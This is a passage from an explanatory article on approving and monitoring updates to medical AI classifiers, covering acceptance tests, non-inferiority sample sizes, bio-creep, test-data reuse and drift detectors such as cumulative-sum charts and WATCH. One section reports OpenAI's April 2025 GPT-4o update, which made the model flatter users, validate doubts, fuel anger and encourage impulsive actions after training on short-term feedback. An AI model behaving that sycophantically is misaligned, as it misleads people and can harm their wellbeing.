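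v1 detects 5 more of every 100 diseased patients in the new population but 8 fewer in the original one. It therefore detects more patients in total only if more than 8/13 (about 62%) of all diseased patients come from the new population.

The pattern also occurs in real data. In the worst case Wu and colleagues found, retraining cut a collapsed-lung network's c-statistic from 0.878 to 0.610 at its original hospital but raised it from 0.782 to 0.850 at the new one. Learning was 0.068 and potential was 0.096, so the headline score fell by only 0.028.

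### The X-ray experiments

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures in three experiments with ResNet-18 networks, including the shift across three populations described earlier. They drew the X-rays from two public collections and treated each combination of collection and X-ray technology as a separate population. Besides the 300 test patients, every step used 1,050 patients for training and 150 for tuning, and half of each group had the disease. They scored the models by c-statistic, averaged over the 25 repetitions.

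In the first experiment, the data shifted gradually from one patient population to another over four updates. Potential was highest when the new population first appeared, and learning closely followed potential. The c-statistic and retention stayed fairly stable.

The researchers then repeated this with every layer frozen except the last. Learning stayed below potential at every step and the c-statistic gradually declined, while retention held steady. The measures therefore correctly showed that the network had kept what it knew but could not adapt enough. This is also direct evidence that updating only the last layer can limit a model's ability to adapt.

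In the third experiment, which had three populations, the patient mix changed faster. Learning and potential jumped at the first and third updates, when new populations arrived, and dropped at the other two. At the third update, the c-statistic fell slightly while retention rose, because the new test patients were harder to classify but training on harder X-rays had improved the network's results on the earlier ones.

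The gradual changes made good retention easier, because each step's data included part of the previous step's. Using equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients removed any effect of disease frequency. The c-statistic also cannot detect a change in calibration or a badly placed threshold. A manufacturer has only one history of its product, so it cannot average over 25 repetitions. With 150 diseased and 150 healthy patients, a c-statistic of 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, as large as the learning in the worked example. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces the uncertainty in their difference, but a small learning value may still be noise.

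### Two ways the measures can mislead over a year

Adding up the learning from successive updates can give a nonsensical total. Suppose the test patients alternate each month between two hospitals, and each version scores 0.90 at the hospital it has just learned from and 0.80 at the other. Every update then shows learning of 0.10, for a total of 1.20 after twelve updates, although the product is no better than at the start. This is another reason to compare the current version directly with v0.

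Retention can hide worse performance on the original patients because it gives less weight to older data. Burgon and colleagues multiply the weight by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for each step back in time, so the original test data count for 10% of retention at the fourth update and 0.16% at the twelfth. If v12's sensitivity on the original patients fell from 0.90 to 0.60, retention would drop by only 0.0005. Burgon and colleagues allow for other weights, but for a monthly product, reporting the score on the original reference set separately is simpler.

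### When the old patients no longer matter

Low retention is harmless if the product no longer serves the patients on whom it now performs worse. For example, if every hospital has replaced an old type of scanner, poor results on images from that scanner may affect nobody. The manufacturer has to confirm with each hospital that the program no longer receives these images, because one site may have kept an old machine as a spare, and doctors may run old X-rays through the program to see how a disease has progressed. The scanner also remains part of the approved use until the manufacturer removes it.

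Low retention can be desirable, for example when a committee changes the definition of a disease. The manufacturer then has to correct the labels in the reference set and score v0 again. Otherwise, the new version's correct answers will look like negative flips.

Cormier and colleagues warn that a fixed reference set eventually differs from the cases a model receives in use. Suppose 40% of the reference X-rays come from the retired scanner, and a new version gains 5 points of sensitivity on the other images but loses 8 on those. Its overall sensitivity on the reference set falls by 0.2 points, although it is more sensitive on the images the hospitals now take.

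If the manufacturer replaced the old X-rays with new ones, it could no longer compare updated models with v0's approved figures, which hold only for the original set. It can instead keep that set intact and add a dated set of X-rays from recent patients each year. It runs v0 on each new set, saves the scores, and reports each year's results separately. When a scanner goes out of use, its images stay in the archive but no longer count towards the figures for current patients.

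## Deciding whether an update may replace the model in use

The manufacturer needs a rule for deciding from these measurements whether hospitals should get the new version. It has to set the rule before testing, because afterwards it is easy to justify a limit that the new version happens to meet.

### An acceptance test for the X-ray classifier

The steps start with the easiest checks and end with those that expose patients to the new version. A candidate that fails any step stays out of use.

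1. Freeze the candidate. The manufacturer stores the new version with its preprocessing, threshold and calibration. Any later change makes it a new candidate, and the test starts again.
2. Compare it on the reference set with both v0 and the version in use. Its sensitivity and specificity may be at most 3 points below v0's, and it must also stay within a set margin of the version in use.
3. Check the subgroups and the negative flips. Radiologists look at every X-ray of a diseased patient that the current version flags and the candidate clears.
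4. Run it silently. The candidate scores all new X-rays at the twenty hospitals, but doctors see only the current version's answers.
5. Release it to two hospitals for a month.
6. Release it to the other eighteen.

Silent running can reveal faults that a stored test set misses, such as new preprocessing code that misreads one hospital's files. Nobody acts on the candidate's answers, so they can't distort the outcomes the manufacturer will use to judge it, although the current version's answers still can.

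The month at two hospitals yields about 20 confirmed disease cases, too few to detect a small loss of accuracy. A version with a sensitivity of 0.90 would miss two of them on average, and a version at 0.87 would miss 2.6. A version that had fallen to 0.60 would miss about eight, so this step can catch a severe failure. It also shows how doctors react when the model starts giving different answers for familiar kinds of X-ray.

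A rule that an update must pass a separate test in every subgroup can block nearly all updates. Suppose the manufacturer tests ten subgroups, and a version that is truly as good as the old one has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. For small groups, such as patients with pacemakers, it is more practical to limit the number of negative flips and have a radiologist review each one.

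### How many patients the test needs

Finding no significant difference between an update and the old version is not enough reason to accept the update, because small tests rarely detect differences. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the update is worse by at least a given margin, and the manufacturer has to show that the data rule this out. The manufacturer calculates a lower confidence limit for the difference in performance (new minus old) and accepts the update only if that limit is above minus the margin.

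The approximate number of cases needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance / margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of accepting a version that is worse by exactly the margin, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of accepting one that is truly as good as the old version.

Suppose the manufacturer compares the new version's sensitivity with a fixed target of 0.90, allowing a margin of 3 percentage points. Each diseased patient counts as 1 if the program finds the disease and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, and the manufacturer needs about 620 diseased patients for the test.

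Running both versions on the same patients requires fewer patients than running each on a separate group. If the versions disagree on 4% of the diseased patients, the difference between their results is 1 or −1 for those patients and 0 for the other 96%. The variance of the difference is then 0.04, and about 275 diseased patients are enough.

| Comparison of sensitivity | Disease cases needed | Months at 200 cases a month |
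|---|---|---|
| New version against a fixed target, 3-point margin | 620 | 3.1 |
| Two versions on separate patients, 3-point margin | 1,240 for each version | 12.4 |
| Two versions on the same patients, 3-point margin | 275 | 1.4 |
| The same, if the new version is truly 1 point worse | 620 | 3.1 |
| Two versions on the same patients, 1-point margin | 2,470 | 12.4 |

In the earlier comparison on 1,000 diseased patients, v1 and v0 classified 50 patients differently, and v1's sensitivity was 1 point lower. The lower confidence limit is −2.2 points, so v1 passes if the margin is 3 points. If the same percentages had come from 200 patients, the limit would be −3.6 points and v1 would fail.

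Testing on new patients takes longer than the table suggests. Collecting 275 cases takes about six weeks, and confirming the last diagnoses takes another three months. A manufacturer that updates every month therefore can't test each version on fresh cases before releasing it. It can either rely on the reference set, where the diagnoses are already known, or release only two or three versions a year.

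The manufacturer has to justify the margin, which the formula doesn't determine, by weighing what happens to the extra patients the program misses against the update's benefits.

### Twelve small losses

A manufacturer might compare each update only with the version before it and accept a loss of up to 1 percentage point in sensitivity. If every update loses the full point, all twelve updates in a year pass, yet sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.78. With a 3-point margin, it could fall to 0.54.

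Comparing each version with v0 stops the decline in sensitivity at 0.87, because v3 passes and v4, at 0.86, fails. But if the rule requires only a measured sensitivity of at least 0.87 on 1,000 diseased patients, sampling error will let a version whose true sensitivity is 0.86 pass about one time in five. The non-inferiority test is stricter, because a version whose true sensitivity is exactly 0.87 passes it only 5% of the time.

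Statisticians call this stepwise deterioration "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was tested against. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, with manufacturers who keep proposing new versions of a classifier. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

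In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 runs.

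| Policy | What a new version is compared with | Steady decline | Alternating quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; the original stays in use | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Nothing; every update goes into use | Useless | 0.711 |
| Baseline | The original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Reset | The version in use | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| BABR | Every version approved so far | 0.777 | 0.799 |

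Reset let the model's performance decline gradually, as in the example of the twelve updates. Baseline prevented that but failed when the quality of updates alternated, because a much-improved model could lose most of its gain and still beat the original. If v6 of the X-ray classifier reached a sensitivity of 0.95, a v7 at 0.88 would pass a comparison with v0 alone. The acceptance test therefore compares each candidate with both v0 and the version in use.

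BAC and BABR also limit how often a bad update is approved by chance. BAC ("bad approval count") keeps the expected number of bad approvals below a chosen level, set in these simulations at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Testing a new candidate uses part of this error allowance, and that part becomes available again once the test is outside the window. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") allows more bad approvals if the model keeps improving, by increasing the manufacturer's allowance whenever a new version proves better than the last benchmark.

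This protection delays good updates. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the model on a growing data set. Every policy ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95 except Fixed, whose locked model stayed at 0.57. But averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 0.92 with Blind and only 0.83 with BAC, because patients had to wait longer for the better versions under BAC.

These error guarantees assume that patients don't change much. When Feng and colleagues simulated changes that kept reversing which version was better, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, while the locked model had 0.77. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles updates in between.

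### Approving updates while patients change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, looked for a policy that copes with such changes. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from accepting every update to accepting none, and shifts weight towards those that have worked. After each batch of confirmed cases, it multiplies each strategy's weight by

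e^(−λ × loss)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With λ = 1.6, about the average in the simulations, two strategies with losses of 0.10 and 0.30 go from equal weights to 58% and 42% after one batch. After ten batches with the same losses, the weights are 96% and 4%.

The product can also abstain, which for the X-ray classifier would mean that the radiologist reads the image without a score. The manufacturer sets a fixed penalty for each abstention, and the method abstains more often when all the available versions perform badly. It chooses which patients to abstain on at random, so it doesn't target the hardest X-rays.

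This option makes it possible to guarantee that the expected average loss stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin, whatever updates the manufacturer proposes. In the simulations the margin was 60% of the abstention loss, so an abstention loss of 0.10 gives a limit of 0.16. The proof assumes that patients change by no more than a known amount from one period to the next and that the manufacturer gets correct diagnoses for a random sample of them. A sudden change in disease or equipment could break the first assumption, and confirming diagnoses selectively breaks the second.

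In four simulations, the twelve-strategy version of the method did as well as the best single strategy or better. Feng also tested the method on Boston intensive care records from 2009 to 2019, and every three months retrained a model that predicts deaths. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. The method kept the average loss at about 0.08, but accepting every update without checking did slightly better, at 0.075. The researchers who released the records had shifted the dates to protect privacy, which probably smoothed out some of the changes. On this evidence, the method is a safeguard, but in a decade with little change a manufacturer would not have needed it and would have done slightly better by accepting every update.

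### Using the same test set again

The reference set becomes less useful each time the manufacturer uses it. If a test wrongly accepts a bad version 5% of the time, twelve independent tests of bad versions have a 46% chance of accepting at least one. Reusing the same X-rays adds a further problem, because the developers keep the changes that passed and drop those that failed. Some of those changes passed only by chance on those particular patients, and the next candidate builds on them. After many rounds, the model performs better on the reference set than on patients in general.

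Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) show how large this effect can be in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Their simulated developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and, whenever one passed, pushed further in the same direction. With an ordinary test at the 10% level, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of the runs. Judged by the tests, the c-statistic had risen by at least 0.02 by the end, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

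One remedy is to tell the developers only whether each candidate passed. But each new candidate may still depend on all the earlier answers, so twelve rounds allow for 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible candidates. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of possible tests. For the X-ray classifier, the error allowed per test falls from 5% to 0.0012%, and the paired comparison requires about 1,140 disease cases instead of 275. If the manufacturer fixed all twelve candidates in advance, it would divide by only 12 and need about 540 cases.

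Feng and colleagues designed corrections that waste less of the permitted error. When a candidate passes, its share carries over to later tests. The corrections also account for the correlation between test results that arises because successive versions make many of the same mistakes. In the most powerful method, the developers write down beforehand how they would update the model if they never saw a test result, and the test becomes easier to pass the closer they stay to that plan.

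In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests of mostly good updates, an average of two updates passed under the Bonferroni correction and 5.5 under the most powerful method. The final approved models had c-statistics of 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, when the researchers retrained a model that predicts low blood pressure in intensive care, using 500 stored admissions for every test.

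Fresh cases avoid the problem altogether, but they arrive slowly. The manufacturer of the X-ray classifier could withhold the reference set from the developers and tell them only whether an update passed or failed. This conflicts with learning from negative flips, because a developer who corrects the model's errors on the flipped X-rays is training on the test set. The radiologists who review the flips should therefore report to whoever decides on the update, and the developers should work from a separate collection of X-rays.

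### AEGIS

*AEGIS* turns such rules into software that makes a decision after every round of retraining. Its designers tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, using the rules below. The software checks the rules in order and stops at the first that applies.

| Decision | Rule for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version |
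| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or a fairness or explanation check raises a concern |
| Approve | None of these applies |

A separate alarm covers the version already in use, so the software can approve a new version while warning about the old one. It can also reject the new version while the old one is failing, which leaves the manufacturer with no safe version to release.

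The sepsis test used 11 rounds. The first six, on patients from one hospital, all ended in approval. The designers built the other five to trigger particular decisions. Sensitivity fell to 0.702 after the model was trained on data that included patients from a second hospital. This was above the minimum of 0.65 but 0.021 below the first version's 0.723, so the software flagged the model for clinical review. In the last round, the designers corrupted the labels of a large batch, sensitivity dropped to 0.428, and the software rejected the model. A rule with only the 0.65 minimum would also have rejected that model, but it would not have flagged the earlier drop to 0.702.

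The software's decision to approve the model in the round after the clinical review is harder to defend, because sensitivity was even lower, at 0.697. The new batch had triggered the alarm for the version in use, and in that situation the full system defers the comparison with the first version. Without the deferral, this update would also have gone to review. A manufacturer that copied the rules would need to decide whether an emergency in the field justifies a weaker test.

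The second trial used real differences between groups of patients. The model outlined brain tumours on scans, and the designers scored its overlap with experts' outlines from 0 to 1. They tested every version on the same 200 patients, all scanned after treatment. The seventh version scored 0.742. As the designers added pre-treatment scans to the training data, the next five versions scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. The software rejected all five because it allowed no drop in score from the last approved version.

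When the designers allowed a loss of 0.019, all five versions passed. Approving the first made 0.723 the new standard, the next version was only 0.009 below that, and so on down to 0.698, which was still above the fixed minimum of 0.676. A real model, tested on real scans, had deteriorated step by step. But if no loss is allowed, one lucky score can block every later update. Patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.31, so an average over 200 patients has a standard error of about 0.022, which is more than the 0.019 allowed.

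The same weakness affects the sepsis results. The test set had 4,067 patients, but if sepsis was as common there as in the first training set, only about 360 of them had it. The standard error of the sensitivity would then be about 0.024, which is larger than the 0.015 that triggers a review. When the designers resampled the test patients, the decision to ask for clinical review came out the same only 59% of the time. For test sets below about 500 cases, *AEGIS* recommends non-inferiority tests based on confidence intervals, but the trials compared plain scores and reused the same test set in every round without correcting for it. The designers describe the work as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds, so it shows that such rules can run automatically, but not whether they would protect patients.

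### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An acceptance test can protect only the qualities it measures. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, partly because of the possible effects on mental health.

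OpenAI trains its models partly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. It first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may well reward an answer that agrees with them, even if a year of such answers would harm them. If a company also used thumbs-up ratings as its acceptance test, a more flattering model would score better than its predecessor and pass.

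OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a trial release to 1% of them would have reached 5 million. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the update's withdrawal, changes to training and to the model's standing instructions, and further safeguards for honesty.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, and quotes OpenAI's explanation that it makes such updates by starting from a pre-trained base model. Each update was therefore a separate version that OpenAI could test before release, not the result of continuous learning. OpenAI could also return users to an earlier version within days because it still existed.

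### When the model changes with every case

If a model learns from every case, each version is replaced before 275 confirmed disease cases can be collected to test it. Silent running and a trial at two hospitals also fail because the model changes during the test. Hellmeier and colleagues call this kind of learning currently impractical for diagnostic devices, because the manufacturer can't keep track of versions or show that the product behaves consistently. They prefer retraining in batches.

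For most diagnostic products, the manufacturer can use the compromise described earlier. One copy of the model learns while its answers stay hidden, and every few months the manufacturer runs a frozen version of that copy through the acceptance test.

If the product has to learn while in use, the manufacturer can automatically run the reference set after each nightly update and undo any update that crosses a limit. This needs no new diagnoses, and scoring a thousand stored X-rays takes little time. But a check with a 5% error lets through about one in every 20 bad updates. The model also keeps only the changes that pass, so it gradually adapts to the reference set, which stops being an independent test much sooner than with monthly updates.

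The manufacturer can also test the learning procedure by replaying patient records from past years many times, in different orders and with deliberate faults such as wrong labels or a broken scanner, and recording the largest fall in sensitivity. The result applies only to the kinds of change in those replays. The limits on training described earlier add some protection, particularly recalibration, which is guaranteed not to do much worse than v0. Abstaining when recent results are poor also adds some protection.

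An artificial arm or an implant that adapts to one person is the hardest case, because no reference set contains that person's future signals. The manufacturer can still specify what the device must never do, such as exceed a certain force or dose, and enforce that limit with separate software that doesn't learn. Ordinary acceptance tests work for that software.

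## Detecting drift in use and returning to an earlier version

An update that passes its acceptance test can still perform poorly in use because the patients change or the test missed something. After release, the manufacturer can monitor the model's input images, its output scores, and how often its results match confirmed diagnoses.

### Inputs, outputs and confirmed results

The images give the earliest signal of drift. *RAISE*, a safety plan for AI in radiology (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), recommends that software check every image for the right body part, scanner settings within set limits, and excessive noise or movement. These checks can reveal a scanner change on the day it happens. They can't show whether the model's answers are still right, because many image changes don't affect it.

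The scores are available just as quickly. If 10% of patients have the disease, v0 flags 225 of every 1,000 patients, given its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85. If the program starts to flag 300, it may be raising more false alarms, or the disease may have become more common. Only confirmed diagnoses can show which, and for the X-ray classifier they take three months, so a fall in accuracy in January doesn't appear in the figures until April.

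*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared these signals on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average c-statistic of a model for detecting 14 conditions hardly changed during the first wave. But a statistical test that compared new images and model outputs with earlier ones detected the arrival of COVID-19 patients, though with a delay.

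When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the scores averaged over all conditions changed by less than 3%, but the scores for single conditions were more sensitive. The steady average could mean the change was harmless, or it could have hidden some harm. A manufacturer that watches only the overall figure could miss a problem with one disease.

The test also needed many images. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases the researchers tried. A small hospital could take months to produce 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied in ways that Kore and colleagues couldn't explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%.

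### Detectable changes and harmful ones

An input alarm may be unrelated to harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed this by altering the internal features of two chest X-ray networks in ways that do not affect the last layer's output. For example, if a score is the sum of two features, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other leaves the score unchanged. Every score stayed the same, but a monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

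The researchers then changed the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while the feature monitors did no better than assuming average harm every time. However, a feature monitor best predicted losses in the c-statistic, so neither kind of monitor is enough alone. Both networks fell below the study's own minimum accuracy on these images, and Badea and colleagues make no clinical claim.

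A detectable change in the inputs sometimes also harms the model's performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the images suddenly came from another manufacturer's equipment, a drift test clearly detected the change and the model's c-statistic fell. Since only some detectable changes are harmful, an input alarm is a good reason to collect diagnoses sooner, but not to retrain the model at once.

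### Running v0 silently beside the current version

v0 doesn't learn, so if it starts to flag more patients, the cause must lie in the images or in the software around the model. If v0 and the current version give different answers to the same image, the cause is what the model has learned. The manufacturer can therefore run v0 on every new X-ray without showing its answers to doctors, and needs no diagnoses to compare the two.

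| v0 flags, per 1,000 patients | Current version flags | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 225, as at validation | 225 | No change in the alarm rate |
| 300 | 300 | The patients or images have changed |
| 225 | 300 | The model has changed |
| 300 | 225 | Both have changed, in opposite directions |

The last row could mean that the current version has improved or that it has become worse. If new scanner software makes healthy lungs look diseased, v0's 75 extra alarms are false and the current version has learned to avoid them. But if the disease has become more common, the extra alarms may be correct and the current version may have learned to miss sick patients. Monitoring only the current version would reveal neither change.

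Equal totals can also hide disagreements about individual patients, so the manufacturer has to count those as well. The manufacturer also can't use v0 to detect a change in the correct diagnosis for an image. If a committee redefines the disease, v0's outputs stay the same, and its alarm rate stays at 225.

Silent comparison also raises an ethical question. When v0 flags a patient whom the current version has cleared, the manufacturer has a possible warning that no doctor has seen. The manufacturer should decide before release who will read these X-rays and how soon.

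### How often a monthly test raises a false alarm

Once diagnoses arrive, the obvious check is a monthly test of whether sensitivity has fallen below 0.90. At the usual 5% level, each test of an unchanged model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 24 months, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

The monthly test also has low statistical power. With 200 disease cases a month, the standard error of the sensitivity is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so chance alone often moves the measured value by 2 points. If the true sensitivity fell to 0.87, the test would detect the drop only about 40% of the time.

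Checking a model for drift more often makes false alarms more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated multiple series of yes-or-no results with a constant average and calculated an ordinary confidence limit designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The limit met that target when they checked each series once. When they kept checking as results arrived, the share of series with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

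The manufacturer could use a stricter level for each test, but then it would detect even fewer real falls. A better approach is to combine the evidence from several months.

### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, adds up small excesses until they are too large to blame on chance. The X-ray classifier should miss about 20 of 200 disease cases a month at a sensitivity of 0.90, and 26 at 0.87. The manufacturer takes the halfway point, 23, and updates a running total each month:

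total(new) = max(0, total(old) + missed cases − 23)

A good month lowers the total, but never below zero, so a year of good results can't cancel out a later decline. The manufacturer raises an alarm when the total reaches 12. Suppose hospitals use v1 in month 1, v2 in month 2 and so on, with these results:

| Month | Missed cases out of 200 | Sensitivity | Missed cases minus 23 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
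| 1 | 22 | 0.890 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.905 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.870 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 27 | 0.865 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.875 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.870 | 3 | 12 |

None of these months has the 28 missed cases needed to fail the ordinary test, but the chart raises an alarm in month 6. The total was last at zero in month 2, which suggests that the trouble began around then.

With these settings, an unchanged program sets off a false alarm less than once in ten years on average, and a fall to 0.87 takes four to five months to detect. A monthly test with about as few false alarms would need 32 missed cases and take about eight months to detect the same fall. The wait for diagnoses adds three months in either case.

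The chart depends on an accurate estimate of v0's sensitivity. If the true value was always 0.89 and the validation study slightly overestimated it, the chart will give a false alarm every two to three years. The manufacturer should carry the running total over to each new version. If the total went back to zero each month, a long series of small losses would never trigger an alarm.

The same approach can monitor the images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 100 images a day for two months and detected, for example, a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays.

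### Tests that allow constant checking

A cumulative-sum chart will raise a false alarm eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that limits the chance of ever raising one, however often the manufacturer looks. It works in three steps:

1. From the validation data, calculate an upper limit for the original error rate.
2. As diagnoses arrive, calculate a lower limit for the average error rate since release. The method makes this limit wide enough to hold at every moment with high probability.
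3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerated increase.

The test needs no assumption about how the patients change, and it works even when diagnoses arrive late. In one trial with distorted images of handwritten digits, the only distortion that consistently worsened the network's performance was shifting a digit's position, a change that hardly affects a human reader. The test raised an alarm for this distortion but not for the harmless ones.

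The guarantee makes the test slower and less sensitive. Suppose v0 missed 10% of disease cases at validation, and the upper limit on that rate is 12%. With a tolerance of 3 points, the test raises an alarm only when the lower limit on the current product's miss rate exceeds 15%, so a steady miss rate of 14% will probably never cause one.

Averaging results since release further delays detection. If the program misses 10% of cases for two years and then suddenly misses 20%, the average takes 11 months to pass 13%, even with no sampling error. The manufacturer can avoid this delay by starting a new test every month and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 months. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a related method raises alarms faster when the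 error increases more.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to gather evidence of drift. For each new case with a diagnosis, the software calculates p, the share of reference cases where the model's error was at least as large. p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small values become more common if errors have grown.

The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1. When it bets on small values of p, each case multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. A case with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, these gains and losses average out, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Fourteen cases in a row with p = 0.1 would raise the stake to 111 and trigger an alarm.

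A basic version of this test would also react to harmless changes, such as a slightly younger patient group. WATCH therefore gives more weight to reference cases that resemble current patients, and raises an alarm only if the errors are still unusual after this weighting. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If both monitors raise an alarm, the patients have probably changed too much for the weighting to correct. If only the main monitor does, the same inputs probably now lead to different outcomes.

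On three data sets, WATCH detected a harmful change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, 603 and 803. Prinster and colleagues later corrected a theorem that was missing an assumption, but report that this doesn't affect the experiments.

Both studies monitored a model that didn't change. For a learning product, the manufacturer can apply the same test to v0's silent answers. If the test raises an alarm for both v0 and the current version, the patients or the diagnoses have probably changed. If it raises an alarm only for the current version, the learning is the more likely cause.

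### When diagnoses are late or missing

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's error rate by combining a few confirmed answers with many unconfirmed ones. Suppose a second model reads 1,500 X-rays that have no confirmed diagnosis, and its readings imply that the classifier is wrong on 14% of them. On another 100 X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis, the second model's readings imply an error rate of 12%, but the true rate is 15%. The second model therefore underestimates the error rate by 3 percentage points, and adding these to the 14% gives a corrected estimate of 17%.

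In Zhang and colleagues' test on small photographs, each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method that combined both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, a modest gain over the method that used only labelled images, which raised one at about step 800. A method without any labels raised no alarm. Zhang and colleagues accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm. The correction works only if the labelled cases are a fair sample of current patients, and the cases whose diagnoses arrive first usually aren't.

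In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) detect drift without new diagnoses. They train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, then track how many cases the second model marks as risky. The second model can be quite poor at estimating the size of an error, as long as it ranks most large errors above small ones. In their tests it found between 40% and 90% of the large errors. Usually less than 25% of the cases it marked were false alarms, but in some tests this reached 40%.

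Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that the second model doesn't mark more harmless cases in use than it did during calibration, and checking this requires diagnoses. Label-free methods also can't detect a change in the correct diagnosis for the same image. If doctors redefine the disease, for example, the X-rays and scores will stay the same.

### When the program's alarms distort the results

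Diagnoses can mislead even when they arrive on time. In the earlier example of a program that predicts low blood pressure, successful treatment made correct alarms look false, which lowered the recorded sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.75. Running v0 silently doesn't solve this, because doctors act only on the current version's alarms.

Suppose 100 patients would develop low blood pressure without treatment. Both versions flag 81 of them, the current version alone flags 9, v0 alone flags 5, and neither flags the remaining 5. The true sensitivities are 0.90 for the current version and 0.86 for v0. Treatment then prevents low blood pressure in two-thirds of the patients the current version flagged.

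| Flagged by | Without treatment | Recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 81 | 27 |
| Current version only | 9 | 3 |
| v0 only | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

In the records, the current version found 30 of the 40 patients (0.75) and v0 found 32 (0.80). The worse model, v0, looks better in these figures, and a manufacturer that trusted them would wrongly return to it.

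One solution is to hide the alarms for a random 10% of patients and compare the versions only on them. But if the hospital has 1,000 patients a month, only about ten of the 100 patients whose alarms are hidden will develop low blood pressure, so collecting 200 cases takes 20 months. Hiding an alarm that probably helps patients is also hard to justify, though less so while nobody knows whether a new version helps.

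The hospital could instead assign each ward at random to v0 or the current version and count how many patients in each group develop low blood pressure. This measures whether patients benefit, which is more useful than knowing which version predicts better. Where random assignment isn't possible, experts who don't know about the alarms can judge from the records whether each patient needed treatment.

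### Checking patients the program cleared

For the X-ray classifier, the bias comes instead from doctors ordering more tests for flagged patients. The hospitals can correct this by testing a random sample of unflagged patients and giving each sampled patient more weight.

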